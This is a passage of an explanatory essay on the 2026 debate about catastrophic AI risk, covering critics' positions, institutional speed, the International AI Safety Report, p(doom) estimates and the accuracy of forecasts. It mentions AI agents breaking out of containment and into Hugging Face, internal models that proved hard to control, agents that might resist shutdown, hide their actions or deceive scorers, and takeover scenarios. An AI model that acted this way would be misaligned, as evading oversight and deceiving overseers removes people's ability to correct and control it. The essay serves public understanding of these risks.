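Sharp also pointed to earlier alarms. In 2019 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a small ancestor of ChatGPT, was too dangerous to release. OpenAI published the full model nine months later without serious consequences. This is a fair example of excessive caution, although OpenAI was mainly worried about spam and fake news. Sharp's other example is Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years. That period has not ended, so it is too early to count the warning as a mistake.

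Other critics were more interested in who was giving the warning than in the probability. The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. His objection would still matter if Amodei were right about the danger, because a company is a poor choice to write rules it stands to profit from.

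### Slow institutions

On 10 November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan announced a new research organisation and set out their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change, a position that does not depend on AI being weak. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on the resilience of society.

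The position grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and objected to treating AI as a separate species. After electric motors became available, factories took decades to reorganise around them. If companies take as long to rebuild mines and chip factories around AI, AI will depend on human workers for decades, however clever it becomes.

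This argument is strong when applied to upkeep without people, and to any takeover that needs a robot economy. It applies less to hacking, because an intruder does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Slow organisations are easier targets if they take months to repair faults that an AI can find in minutes. AI companies also adopt their own models much faster than a hospital or a mining company would.

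Kapoor and colleagues also describe a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can check whether an AI has broken into a server, but keeping a plot secret for years is open-ended, and an AI would get little useful practice at it. If the gap lasts, AI could become an excellent hacker long before it could carry out Bostrom's or Roko's scenario.

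Both sides agree that institutions move slowly but disagree about whether this is good. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He fears that lawmakers will respond too late. Kapoor and colleagues also want serious reforms, but they see institutions as an important source of stability. Slow adoption could protect a country by limiting what an AI can control, while slow law-making could endanger the same country by limiting how quickly people can stop the AI.

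### The official review and the staff

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It found that current systems show early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible. It also reported that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

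The review came out in February, so its "current systems" were older than the models that broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios listed skills that an AI would still have to improve much further, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, getting access to real systems and resisting shutdown. The July agents were already good at getting access but bad at hiding their actions.

The public also cannot see the strongest models. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their best internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future models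 for internal use only.

"Many" could mean dozens of people or thousands, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests. But the account matters for the supercomputer scenario because a model kept for internal use is an AI running in its maker's data centre. Withholding the model from customers protects people from criminals who would misuse it, but offers less protection against the model itself, which may have access to the company's code, its chips and the next model's training. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

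### Estimates that answer different questions

People often call their estimate of the danger "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". The table gives some well-known figures. Axios collected most of them. Three others are medians from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) and a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Time span |
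| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", not defined | None given |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", not defined | None given |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years, when he gave it in 2024 |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
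| Joe Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% | AI that seeks power permanently takes it from people | By 2070 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% | Extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | Human extinction | By 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | Human extinction | By 2100 |

Amodei's figure cannot be compared with Hubinger's, although the two look alike. A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation could be a terrible war or epidemic that people started with AI's help, and most of humanity might survive it. Someone could consistently give such a catastrophe a 25% chance and extinction a 1% chance. The survey's 5% covers both extinction and disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of it is for extinction. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

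Hubinger, Hinton and the tournament's forecasters all estimated the risk of extinction, but over different time spans. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% in ten years would be about 1% a year, more than 200 times the superforecasters' 0.38% over 78 years, which would be about 0.005% a year. But the risk is unlikely to be constant, and if the superforecasters had expected all of it to fall within Hubinger's ten years, his estimate would be about 26 times theirs. Hubinger's estimate is far higher in either case, but the exact ratio is unknown.

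The wording of a question also affects the estimates. Grace and her colleagues asked some of the researchers about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, and others about the same outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI. The second question covers fewer possibilities, so its answer should not be higher, but its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first.

Hinton, whose own figure is in the table, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is making "a wild guess". Hubinger's colleagues are an unusual group, because many people choose to work on alignment after deciding that the danger is high. The figures are more useful for showing what people believe than for choosing a probability.

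### Where people part company

By late 2026 many sceptics accepted more of the scenario than their tone suggested. Sharp could imagine a distant future in which agents escape, roam the internet and scam people for money to pay for computing. The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick found it plausible in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that AIs could hack their way out of containment, and noted that this was already happening. However, he thinks science-fiction scenarios are unhelpful because they do not lead to realistic policies.

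| Who | What they accept | Where they disagree with the most worried researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp | Agents might escape and pay their own way | They may never have aims of their own, and people could still respond |
| Butterick | AIs can break out of containment | Predictions of an AI with malign intentions distract from likelier failures |
| Lee | AI makes attacks faster and cheaper | Defenders can cut off a swarm's computing or make it expensive |
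| Kapoor and colleagues | AI will transform society | Its effects will be no faster than organisations can change |
| Amodei | AI could outrun human control | The right choices could make the risk very small |

The disagreement over AIs' aims is partly about words. Sharp doubts that agents will have "any volition or malicious designs of their own", but the July agents attacked a company without any apparent malice. Butterick has argued since 2024 that failed alignment is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than a malignant AI, and most of the worried researchers would agree. The remaining dispute is over whether an AI will pursue an unintended goal for months and deceive people to protect it, or only cheat on the task in front of it. Developers could learn a good deal about this by watching whether agents begin to deceive people as well as automated scorers.

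Sharp also objects that AI leaders assume "humans will be completely powerless to intervene". Amodei does not assume this. In his November essay, he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the risk depends on what companies and governments do. He considers a full pause impractical and undesirable, but proposes laws that would require outside audits and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help build the next one.

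Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in this way, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60–90 days (Parekh 2026, *AI*), so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he proposes. This illustrates his argument that a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors.

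Amodei claims that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is much more worried than Amodei, complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei does not try to argue this "so much as assert it". The complaint is reasonable given what Hubinger said about having no plan. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, careful work makes success more likely but cannot guarantee it.

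Few of these people dispute that an agent can get beyond its host, the point on which the evidence changed most in 2026. They disagree mainly about whether the AI would then keep working against people, whether anyone would stop it, and how soon machines could replace human workers. Similarly, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises in 2023 gave lower probabilities than he did only to the later premises.

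### Who has predicted AI well so far

One way to choose between the two sides is to see whose past forecasts were more accurate. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public did worst, because they expected much less progress than there was. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

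The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. According to Todd, it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had underestimated progress too. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

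These results weaken the case for dismissing the danger because capable AI is decades away, but they do less to weaken the position of Kapoor and colleagues. AI revenue grew faster than expected, which suggests that customers adopted it quickly, but $100 billion is still less than 0.1% of the world economy.

Company leaders' forecasts also deserve some skepticism. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, he wrote that it was writing most of the code at major AI companies, a change in the direction he had predicted but slower and narrower. If his forecast of 6–12 months for the botnet is wrong in the same way, a swarm might gain the ability a year or two later than he predicted, and over only part of the internet.

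Correcting the superforecasters' timing would not bring their estimate close to Hubinger's. Suppose they had expected dangerous AI to arrive in 2060, with a constant risk from then until 2100 that added up to 0.38%. If it arrives in 2030, there are 70 years of risk instead of 40, and the total rises to about 0.67%. A faster arrival could also make each year more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. But the risk per year would have to be about 15 times higher for the total to reach 10%, and the timing error does not explain a difference that large, so most of the gap must come from the later steps.

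The Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts from its tournament against events in 2025. The superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the AI experts in 2030. It reached that standard in July 2025. But the Institute found no relationship between how accurately people had predicted the near future and how worried they were that AI would cause human extinction.
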